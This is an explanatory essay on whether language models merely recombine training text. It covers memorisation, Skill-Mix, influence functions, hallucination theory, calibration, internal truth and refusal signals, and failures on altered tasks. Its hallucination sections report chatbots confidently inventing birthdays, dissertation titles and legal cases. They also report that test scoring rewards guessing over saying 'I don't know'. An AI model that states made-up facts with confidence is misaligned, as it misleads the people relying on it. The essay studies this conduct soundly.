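Lucky guessing can't explain any of this. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 90% would produce a particular 50-token passage about once in 200 attempts (0.9⁵⁰). When Cooper and colleagues tested Llama models on books published after the models were trained, the probability of reproducing a passage was at most about 1 in 10¹⁶, apart from copyright notices and popular quotations. So the models must have stored the memorised books in some form. Lemley said in The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization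 Crisis* (2026) that he wasn't sure whether to say a model contains a copy or instructions for making one on request.

Reciting a novel is closer to the ordinary meaning of "parrot" than to the 2021 definition, in which Bender and colleagues described haphazard stitching. A system that chose each phrase by how often it follows the last few words would stray from *Harry Potter* within a few sentences, but reciting the book requires a model to follow one source for hundreds of pages. Such recall also refutes the opposite claim, made by some AI companies in court, that models retain only statistical correlations and no particular creative work.

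### How far simple counts predict a transformer

A model could also stitch text together one token at a time, choosing each token from counts of short sequences. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) measured how often predictions from such counts match a transformer's. For each rule, he took up to seven recent tokens, kept some, ignored some and treated others as wildcards, then counted what followed the resulting pattern in the training text. After "the tired dog", one rule uses counts of what followed those exact words, and another uses counts of what followed "the", then any word, then "dog".

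There are several hundred such rules. For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's. On children's stories the transformer had not seen, the chosen rule's most likely next token matched the transformer's 78% of the time, or 79% with a different measure of closeness. On Wikipedia the figure was 68%. These figures are high, given that the transformer's own most likely token matched the actual next token in the stories only 69.6% of the time.

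But Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the transformer's prediction, and with hundreds of candidates, one will often match it. A single rule fixed in advance, which uses the longest recent sequence (up to seven tokens) that occurs in the training text, matched the transformer's prediction 56.7% of the time. Much of the 78% agreement therefore depends on picking the right rule for the context, and Nguyen doesn't explain how a transformer would do that. He calls his rules a description of the predictions rather than an explanation.

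Some of the 22% of predictions that no chosen rule matched are probably noise rather than signs of something deeper. Nguyen trained the same model five times with the data in different orders. His rules described the predictions well when all five versions agreed and tended to do worse when they differed. Still, mismatches add up in longer text. If matches at successive tokens were independent, the rules would match all 20 tokens of a 20-token sentence only 0.78²⁰, or about 0.7%, of the time.

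The models were also small, with 160 million parameters for the stories and 1.4 billion for Wikipedia. Nguyen thinks leading models clearly go well beyond these rules, for example when asked for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics. He suggests rules about categories of words might cover more.

### The skill-combination argument

Another way to test for copying is to ask for text that almost certainly isn't in the training data. Suppose someone wants a few sentences that are about gardening and use five named skills, such as metaphor and a particular form of logical argument. With 100 skills to choose from there are

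100! / (5! × 95!) = 75,287,520

sets of five, and with 1,000 topics there are about 7.5 × 10¹⁰ possible requests. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argued that if the combinations far outnumber the training texts, a model that can handle even a tenth of them must be handling some it has never seen. They offered this against the "stochastic parrots" view, which they took to be that everything a model does was already somewhere in its training data.

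Their theory also predicts that, as models grow, they get better at combining skills almost as fast as they get better at single skills. It assumes that each piece of text draws on a random mix of skills, that prediction error falls with scale along a known curve, and that comprehension failures fall as prediction error does. The first assumption is doubtful, since a sermon and a repair manual draw on very different mixes of skills.

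In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) turned the argument into a test with 101 skills and 100 topics. In one case they asked GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, to write about duelling and combine metaphor, everyday physics, self-serving bias and an argument from statistics. In GPT-4's text, a duellist calls the fight a "dance with steel" and says his victory is as certain as an object's fall. He claims to be nimble because most renowned duellists are, and says that only uneven ground could defeat him.

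Counting combinations is not enough to show that such text is new. The test allows about 7.9 × 10⁹ requests with five skills, while Yu and colleagues estimated that RedPajama, a large public training collection, contains up to 5 × 10¹⁰ sentences. There would be room for an example of every combination. Matching examples are scarce because the skills and topics are rare. Once the 17 most common skills are removed, the average skill appears in at most 1.44% of sentences and the average topic in at most 0.22%. If they occur independently of one another, the expected number of matches for a request is at most

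0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × (5 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 0.07

At least 93% of requests would then have no matching example. GPT-4 got full marks on 12% of all requests. Even if it had succeeded on all of the 7% or fewer that might have a matching example, more than a third of its successes would have been new combinations. With six skills, the expected number of matches falls to 0.001, and GPT-4 still got full marks on 8% of requests.

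Yu and colleagues checked independence only for pairs of skills, and writers who use one rhetorical device probably tend to use others. The five-skill result would disappear if five-skill combinations were twice as common as the formula assumes, while the six-skill result would hold unless six-skill combinations were about 80 times as common. But the 8% success rate appears to come from the original 100 requests after those with common skills were dropped, which would leave about 32 requests and only two or three successes. GPT-4 also graded the responses, with spot checks by the researchers, and the best of three attempts counted.

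If the assumptions hold, the test shows that GPT-4 did not simply retrieve a passage that already met the request. That would rebut the view Arora and Goyal describe, but Bender and colleagues never claimed that a model's sentences already appear in its training text. Mixing familiar skills is also a kind of recombination. The result counts mainly against the word "haphazardly", because random shuffling would almost never illustrate five chosen skills in four sensible sentences.

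### Tracing answers to training documents

Researchers can also start from a particular answer and search the training data for matching text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool built at the Allen Institute for AI that does this across trillions of tokens. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the tool starts at each word of the output, finds the longest sequence that also occurs in the training data, and discards any match that lies inside a longer one. In a short biography of the singer Celine Dion, the matches include "Born on March 30, 1968, in" and "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began".

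A match does not show that the model got the phrase from that document, even though the biography looks stitched together when laid out like this. Anyone who states these facts in plain English will repeat somebody's wording. Exact matching can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. For fragments longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did, because every new name breaks the match.

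Influence functions address the question of cause. They estimate how the probability of an answer would change if one document had counted slightly more in training. The exact method would be to retrain the model without the document and compare, which is impractical for millions of documents. The estimate is

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L

Here f is the log-probability of the answer, and L is the loss on the document. The gradients ∇f and ∇L describe how f and L change when the model's parameters change slightly. The matrix H measures how sharply each change raises the loss on the rest of the training data.

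In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used this method on two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics problems per model, such as (7 − 4) × 7. Then they searched the top 500 documents for the answers. For the smaller model, they found answers to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematics problems. For the larger model, which had more obscure factual questions, they found answers to 30% of the factual questions and none of the mathematics problems.

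Missing answers alone don't explain the difference. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, Ruis and colleagues found the results of individual steps elsewhere in the documents, but those documents had little influence. The influential ones often showed how to do the calculation. For problems about the slope of a line, they included explanations of the formula and JavaScript code that computes the slope. A document that influenced the model's answer to one slope problem also tended to influence its answers to the others, although the numbers differed. For factual questions, the model mostly drew on a different set of documents each time.

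When a model recalls that Everest is 29,029 feet high, it looks much more like it is retrieving something from the training text than when it calculates a slope. The calculation also depends on that text, but the model takes from it a method that it can apply to new numbers. This is recombination only if the term is broad enough to include following a learned procedure, such as carrying a digit in addition.

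The 5 million documents were a small sample of the training data, so they may not have included the most important sources for the mathematics. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the high-ranking documents were clearly relevant and control questions that looked like the problems but needed no reasoning mostly did not show the same shared influence. They chose only problems the models could already solve reliably, and they don't claim that models never retrieve a worked solution. Their method covers only pretraining, so it cannot show what models learn from post-training on problems whose answers are checked.

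## Whether the account explains fluent falsehoods

Language models can recite parts of famous novels word for word, but they also make plausible false statements, called hallucinations, that no document contains. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and each gave a plausible but wrong title and the wrong year.

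### Truth as a by-product

The stochastic parrot account has a simple explanation for fluent falsehoods. If a model chooses words by how often they go together, the same process produces a sentence with the right date and one with the wrong date, so it is no surprise that they read equally well. In her Harvey Mudd College lecture, Bender called correct output right "just by chance". She also expected little help from retrieval, in which a program looks up documents and adds them to the model's prompt. The Student Life quoted her as saying that "paper mache of good data is still paper mache". Bender and Inie object to the words "hallucinating" and "mistakes".

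In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT's output is "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense. For Frankfurt, a liar rejects the truth, while a bullshitter pays no attention to it. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a visiting politician who says that the people make the town wonderful, without knowing or caring whether this is true. Hicks and his co-authors distinguish hard bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, from soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. They count any absence of concern for truth as indifference, so by their definition a program with no attitudes produces soft bullshit.

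Fisher thinks a lack of concern for truth isn't enough to make something a bullshitter. The wind can make a noise like "shhh" with no concern for truth, but nobody calls it a bullshitter. She proposes that a model bullshits when it responds to a factual question with a claim it has not first assessed for truth. She argues that, on this definition, models can bullshit but don't have to. In October 2023, ChatGPT produced a detailed story for her about John Major, the former British prime minister, falling into a pond in front of photographers. In November, the same prompt produced the reply that there was no record of such an incident.

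Fisher suspected that ChatGPT had begun to check its claims, but two replies aren't enough to show that. The difference could be due to random sampling, or OpenAI may have trained the model to question odd premises. Her definition does make the charge testable, because researchers can look for signs that a model assesses claims and that this affects what it writes. Under the definition of soft bullshit, the charge would apply even if a model never produced a falsehood.

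### Birthdays that appear once

A language model can make things up even if its training text contains no errors and it predicts text very well. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved this of calibrated models for arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days to which she gives a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense if the claims it produces with a given probability appear in real text with that same frequency, on average.

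Suppose the training text states somebody's birthday 1,000 times, and 200 of these statements concern people whose birthday it gives only once. An estimate devised by Alan Turing covers such cases: the share of observations that have occurred only once is roughly the chance that the next observation will be new. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, about one in five of her next sightings should be of a new species. Likewise, about a fifth of the birthday statements that people go on to write will concern people whose birthday the training text lacks. A calibrated model devotes about the same share of its own birthday statements to such people. It has nothing to go on, so it picks the right date one time in 365, and its error rate is

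0.2 × 364/365 ≈ 0.199

or just under a fifth.

The 200 birthdays that appear once are used only to estimate how much is missing from the text, and the model may have stored all of them correctly. The calculation divides by the number of statements, not the number of people. If the text covered 1,000 people, 200 of them once and the other 800 five times each, it would contain 4,200 statements, and the expected error rate would be 200/4,200, or about 5%.

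Kalai and Vempala considered only text that a model generates without a prompt. Kalai and colleagues extended the result to questions and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. For birthdays, they proved that with a probability of at least 99%

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose fact appears only once, and δ measures how miscalibrated the model is. When N is 1,000, the third term is larger than 2, so the theorem guarantees no minimum error rate, and a fifth is only a reasonable expectation. With 100 million examples and the same share, a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least 18% of the time.

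The theory predicts different error rates for different kinds of fact. In Kalai and Vempala's hypothetical example, half of all posts about lunches contain a fact found nowhere else, so a calibrated model would make up about half of the lunches it describes. The title of a published article usually appears in many places, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. Chatbots did so anyway, and lawyers who relied on invented cases had to pay a $5,000 fine. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store every title. There is also no statistical reason for a model to misjudge which of two numbers is larger, because it can learn the rule.

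None of this depends on how a model works inside. Kalai and Vempala expect that even an ideal, superintelligent model would hallucinate if its goal were predictive accuracy. A writer who understood every word would also have to invent details, such as what someone ate for lunch, if the job were to produce text statistically like the web. The fact that models hallucinate therefore fits the parrot account but is no reason to prefer it.

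In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) drop the requirement that the model be calibrated. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data, and they prove that a model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate. Adding training data does not by itself solve the problem.

The proof gives weaker support than it seems to for the view that models are reliable only when they repeat their training text, because it assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. That is roughly right for strangers' birthdays but wrong for addition, since anyone who has seen thousands of correct sums has good reason to expect that 17 + 25 is 42 and not 43. Das and Srivastava also point out that the framework counts any statement the source of the training text can produce as a fact, whatever the statement means. By that standard,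 a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even if it is true.

### Recognising a falsehood and avoiding one

Kalai and colleagues also connect hallucination with a more familiar problem, deciding whether a given statement is true. In their test set, half the statements are true, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half are falsehoods picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this set by accepting statements to which it gives a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods, and rejecting the rest.

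Suppose this classifier wrongly accepts a tenth of the falsehoods. Each of them has a probability above 1/E, so together they make up more than a tenth of what the model writes. Suppose it also wrongly rejects a tenth of the true statements. A calibrated model then devotes a tenth of its own output to statements below the threshold, and nearly all of that output is false if possible falsehoods greatly outnumber truths. The classifier is wrong on 10% of the test set, while at least about 20% of the model's output is false. In general,

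error rate ≥ 2 × (classification error) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of true statements and δ again measures miscalibration. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would lower its cross-entropy loss.

Under the inequality, a model's falsehoods depend on how well its probabilities separate true statements from false ones. The probabilities can't do this for strangers' birthdays, because there is no pattern to learn. In other cases the fault lies in the model. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and found one. The task is hard partly because models receive words as tokens such as "D" and "EEP"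 instead of single letters. A model may also repeat popular misconceptions from its training text.

These limits apply to pretrained models. Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable in general, since a program with a calculator and a database of answers could say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would avoid falsehoods by being badly calibrated, because it would not write the variety of things that people do. Bender's explanation starts from training to predict text. The theory supports her on this point, since predicting text well and being truthful are separate goals, and training for one can work against the other.

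### Tests that reward a guess

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but the usual way of grading models discourages it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than abstaining earns. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine grade this way. Developers who want high scores therefore have a reason to train models to guess.

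Kalai and colleagues propose that the instructions for each question state a confidence threshold t, and that a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering with a probability p of being right is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. Someone who is 80% sure would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering and should abstain.

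Figures that OpenAI published with the paper in September 2025 illustrate the difference. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model scored slightly higher on accuracy but produced nearly three times as many falsehoods. Of the questions each model answered, o4-mini got about 24% right and gpt-5-thinking-mini about 46%. If the newer model had the same knowledge and declined questions at random, its share would have stayed near 24%. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of declining, but it suggests that the newer model declined mainly questions it would have got wrong.

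Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a search can fail to find the answer and the test still gives no credit for admitting that. Kalai and colleagues nevertheless cite several studies in which retrieval reduced hallucinations. Those findings are hard to reconcile with Bender's remark about papier mâché if she meant that good sources don't affect how often a system is right.

### Whether confidence follows accuracy

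If models were right only by chance, their confidence would be unrelated to their accuracy. In an early study, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) asked whether three models, including GPT-2, gave well-calibrated probabilities when answering questions. Their answer was "a relatively emphatic no".

Two years later Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, got much better results with Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities the largest model gave its answers closely matched how often they were correct, and calibration generally improved with size. The researchers also asked the model whether its own answers were true or false. Answers it rated more than 50% likely to be true were much more likely to be correct than its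 answers in general. On short-answer questions, its judgements improved when the prompt included several of its other attempts.

These results depended on the format of the question. Replacing one option with "none of the above" sharply reduced both accuracy and calibration, and the model was strongly biased against choosing that option. When the model judged its own answers true or false without examples in the prompt, the probabilities it gave were poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%.

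In another experiment, Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. They then trained it to predict, from the question alone, how likely it was to answer correctly. To score the predictions, one can take a question the model usually gets right and one it usually doesn't, and check how often the first gets the higher prediction. Guessing would score 0.5. The results for the largest model were:

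| Questions | Predictor trained on trivia only | Predictor trained on the first four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Completing stories | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Mathematics word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

A predictor trained only on trivia generalized well to arithmetic but only weakly to stories. It might also have learned which questions are hard in general. To check this, the researchers compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data, and each was slightly better at predicting its own success than the other's. The predicted chance of success also rose when the researchers added a relevant document to the prompt, which suggests that the predictions reflected more than how hard a question looks.

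Post-training can make a model's calibration worse. Kalai and colleagues report that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Chat models trained on human preferences also seemed badly calibrated when Kadavath and colleagues tested them, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. The models had become overconfident, but their probabilities still contained useful information.

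Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a method in 2024 that doesn't require a model to judge itself. It samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy of the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers all say in different words that the capital of France is Paris, there is one group and the entropy is 0. The three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai form three groups, so the entropy is log 3, or about 1.1, the highest value possible with three answers. A high value is a warning that the model is making something up. The method misses falsehoods that a model repeats consistently, as it may do with a popular misconception.

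These findings count against the literal version of "just by chance", because a Magic 8 Ball's answers are no more consistent on easy questions than on hard ones. They don't refute the weaker version, in which a model resembles the clerk with the encyclopaedia. If thousands of documents give Paris as the capital of France, a model that only tracks how words go together will produce "Paris" with high confidence and be right. Even the bigram table is calibrated on its own training text. The true-or-false judgements and the predictions from the question alone are harder to explain this way, because the training text doesn't state which questions a particular model can answer. But an estimate of how often a topic comes up in the text would be enough for much of this success.

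### What happens inside when a model makes something up

The parrot account also implies that true and false statements should look alike inside a model, except for differences such as how common their wording is. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies that found otherwise. In one, from 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe on a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones, and it did much better than chance on topics it had not seen. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then found that such probes could fail on statements as simple as negations of those in the training set. A probe that works on "Paris is in France" but not on "Paris is not in Germany" is probably detecting something other than truth.

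Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported stronger evidence in 2023. In Llama 2 models they found a direction in the activations that separated true from false statements across several topics, including negated statements. They tested whether the direction merely tracked how likely the text was, and found that this couldn't explain the results. Shifting activations along the direction made the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false, so the model was using this information. But they used short, uncontroversial statements, such as ones about which country a city is in, so the results don't show that a model has a general representation of truth that covers disputed or complicated claims. The direction might instead represent what people commonly believe.

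Javier Ferrando and colleagues looked for a signal more closely tied to hallucination, one that shows whether a model recognises the person or thing in a question. In a 2024 paper on Google's Gemma 2 models, they found some features that became active for well-known athletes, films, songs and cities, and others that became active for names the model didn't recognise. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat model refuse questions about famous people, while strengthening the "known" feature made it answer questions about people it knew nothing about with invented details. The researchers found these features using tools trained on the pretrained model, which suggests that post-training taught the chat model to use a signal that already existed.

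In 2025 Anthropic researchers described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for declining to answer were active by default, and recognising a familiar name suppressed them. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model recognised the name and answered basketball. Asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name, it declined. When the researchers suppressed the refusal, it claimed that he played chess. The mechanism can also fail without interference. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that he had not written. The researchers attribute this to the model recognising his name, which switched off the refusal, but being unable to recall the title of one of his papers.

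This explanation is more specific than the parrot account. It predicts that a model should often invent details when it recognises a name but not the requested detail, and that editing one signal can turn an honest refusal into a falsehood or the reverse. However, the Anthropic researchers traced only a small number of prompts, using a simplified substitute that leaves out part of what the model computes. One mechanism in one model also need not account for most hallucinations. The signal shows whether a person is familiar, which a model could get from how often the name occurs in its training text without checking any claim about the person.

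By Fisher's definition, a model that declines to answer because it doesn't recognise a name hasn't assessed whether an answer is true. But it has done more than soft bullshit would require, because an internal signal related to reliability affected what it wrote.

### How much of the pattern the account predicts

The account correctly predicts that a model trained to continue text will produce fluent falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues predict the same without assuming anything about whether a model stitches phrases together or understands them. The account does not predict how often errors should occur. The share of facts that appear only once in the training data gives a minimum error rate for calibrated pretrained models, and the rewards used in post-training can raise or lower the rate substantially.

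The clerk version of the account explains well which facts a model gets wrong. It shows why models are reliable about Einstein's birthday and unreliable about a stranger's, and why they repeat popular mistakes. It works less well for facts that follow a rule, because a model could calculate a sum that was absent from its training text but would have to guess a birthday that was.

The account is weakest on confidence. It gives no reason to expect that a model could be trained to predict which questions it will get right, or that a signal for unfamiliar names would control whether it answers. The prediction that true and false statements look alike inside a model is wrong for the cases researchers have tested. They can still look alike to a reader, because a chatbot usually states a wrong birthday as plainly as a right one. Unless its developers make it express its uncertainty, the reader has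 to check the date elsewhere.

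## Failures on reworded, altered and rare problems

The recombination claim implies that language models should do worse on reworded, altered or rare problems, even when these are no harder than familiar ones. Researchers have looked for such failures since 2019 and have found some in every generation of models they tested. It is less clear what the failures show about how the models work.

### Shortcuts in early models

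In 2019 Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao examined a test of argument comprehension, in which a model reads a claim and a reason for it and picks which of two statements connects them. BERT scored 77%, three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao found that some words, above all "not", appeared more often in the correct statement than in the wrong one. They then added a copy of each question with the claim negated and the correct answer switched, so that no word favoured either choice. BERT did no better than guessing on this version.

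The same year, Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen found a similar shortcut in models that judge whether one sentence entails another. BERT tended to accept an entailment whenever the first sentence contained all the words of the second. It therefore accepted that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor", and it scored far below chance on pairs designed to expose the shortcut. BERT had relied on the shortcut because it nearly always worked on the training data. It could learn a better rule, and judged such pairs much better after the researchers added similar ones to that data.

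### Ciphers with likely and unlikely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) derived predictions about language models from how the models are trained. A system trained to predict internet text should do better on common tasks than on rare ones. It should also do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks with a single correct answer that doesn't depend on probability.

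One of their tasks was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Online forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers. The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words to make less likely versions ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), then shuffled those words to make very unlikely ones. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the very unlikely ones. When it had to reverse the order of a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%.

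The frequency of the task also mattered. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. Ciphers that shift each letter 12 places in the alphabet are less than a hundredth as common online as those that shift each letter 13 places. Given a 12-place cipher of a sentence saying that something was not exactly planned from the beginning, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

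This looks like parroting in its purest form, since the answer is fluent and has almost nothing to do with the message. McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule, which for this task gives

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how common the answer is as a piece of text. Suppose a model decodes imperfectly, and the code fits "emit" ten times as well as "time". If "time" is a hundred times as common, the model will still rate "time" ten times as likely. A perfect decoder would give "time" a fit of zero, so its frequency would make no difference. A model can therefore show this effect even if it has learned the decoding rule, as long as it applies the rule with some uncertainty. A person reading bad handwriting does the same when they guess the more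 common word. McCoy and colleagues claim that some problems are harder for language models than others, not that models can't solve them.

OpenAI's o1, released as a preview in September 2024, was further trained to work through problems step by step before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1 and found that the gap between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%. A gap returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for instance by asking o1 to sort a list of words that all began with "i" in reverse alphabetical order.

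Likely answers were still easier for o1 to produce than unlikely ones. On the shift cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely, a gap at least as wide as GPT-4's. It also tended to use more tokens to reach unlikely answers. This appears to be the latest direct retest, so the strength of the effect in models from 2025 and 2026 is unknown. McCoy and colleagues suggest that running code might remove the effect, though that would improve the product more than the language model inside it.

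### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took eleven tasks that models did well and changed a rule in each. One task was addition, which they changed from base ten to base nine. In base nine the second column counts nines instead of tens, so 15 + 26 is 42, because five and six make eleven, which is one nine and two units. To check that a model had grasped the new rule, they also asked it an easier question that depended on the rule, such as which number comes after 18 in base nine. The answer is 20, because base nine has no digit 9.

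GPT-4 got these results when the prompt told it to think step by step:

| Task | Usual rule | Altered rule | Easier check under the altered rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers (base ten, base nine) | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out what a Python program returns (lists numbered from 0, from 1) | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal (normal start, knights and bishops swapped) | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
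| Naming a note in a famous melody (usual key, other keys) | 64.3% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| Drawing logical conclusions (premises that fit common sense, premises that violate it) | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

Of these tests, chess gives the parrot account the most support. GPT-4 always located the swapped pieces correctly, but its accuracy in judging the openings was barely above the 50% expected from guessing. It seems to have relied more on familiarity with ordinary openings than on the rules for moving the pieces. On the logic problems, by contrast, it kept most of its accuracy.

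GPT-4's accuracy in arithmetic depended more on how common a number base was than on how close it was to base ten. Without being told to think step by step, GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base eight and 63.0% in base sixteen, which programmers often use. It scored only 23.4% in base nine and 38.4% in base eleven, which are closer to ten.

These scores are low, but a model that could only reproduce familiar sums would have scored close to zero, because the researchers chose sums whose base-ten answers would be wrong. When they put 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base nine rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. Base nine has 72 two-digit numbers, which make 5,184 possible sums, so 16 examples can't supply the answers to the rest. GPT-4 must have been following a procedure, though an unreliable one.

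Its results on longer sums in base nine fit that explanation. Accuracy was 38.6% with two-digit numbers, 32.2% with three digits and 14.6% with four. A procedure that got each column right between 62% and 69% of the time would produce similar scores. The fit is worse in bases eleven and sixteen, where accuracy fell too fast for reliability per column to have stayed constant. In base ten, accuracy fell much more slowly, from 98.2% to 83.4%. Wu and colleagues see this as a sign of memorised sums, but the accuracy of a very reliable procedure would also fall slowly.

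"Reasoning or Reciting?" concludes that models do some of both. Nobody seems to have published a full rerun of its eleven tasks on reasoning models. The closest evidence is o1's good performance on rare versions of common tasks, which suggests that the gaps between familiar and altered versions have narrowed.

### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found a failure that is harder to explain as a rule applied unreliably. They invented facts about fictitious people, such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", and trained GPT-3 on 30 paraphrases of each fact, all with the name and description in the same order. When the description had come first in training, GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked with the description, but the right description 0.1% of the time when asked with the name.

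For other facts, the name had come before the description in the training data. When the researchers gave GPT-3 these descriptions, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the training data. Larger models, more data and different training settings made no difference.

They also tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79% of the time. Given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training text, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals.

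People also find it harder to recall things backwards, such as the alphabet. But Berglund and colleagues know of no case in which people who have learned a fact are completely unable to use it in reverse.

The models can easily infer that B is A when the prompt states that A is B, so they are not missing the logical rule. But they can't do this with a fact stored in their parameters. Berglund and colleagues suggest that this is because training on "A is B" adjusts the model to predict B after A, but not to predict A after B.

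Later work supports this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, compared with 0% for Llama. Fine-tuning Llama differently raised its score by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, and the models did far better on reversal tasks. Golovneva and colleagues say that even training on the whole internet would not solve the problem by itself, because so many facts are rare.

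The reversal curse is therefore a clear case of what the recombination claim describes, because the model has stored a sequence in one direction without the fact it expresses. But the remedy used only text, and the failure comes from training models to predict in one direction, so it doesn't support Bender and Koller's argument that form contains too little information. Research on the problem continued in 2026 with *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*.

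### Word problems with new numbers and irrelevant details

Models can also fail on schoolwork. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular test of primary-school mathematics, into templates with interchangeable names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each, making 50 tests of 100 questions that required the same reasoning as the originals, and tried them on 25 models.

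Scores varied from one version of the test to another. The gap between the best and worst version was more than 12 percentage points for Google's Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues found it surprising that there was any variation, but it is about what chance would produce. On a test of 100 questions, a pupil who gets 80% right and makes mistakes at random has a standard deviation of up to

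√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or four percentage points. Over 50 such tests, one would expect the best and worst scores to lie as much as 18 points apart.

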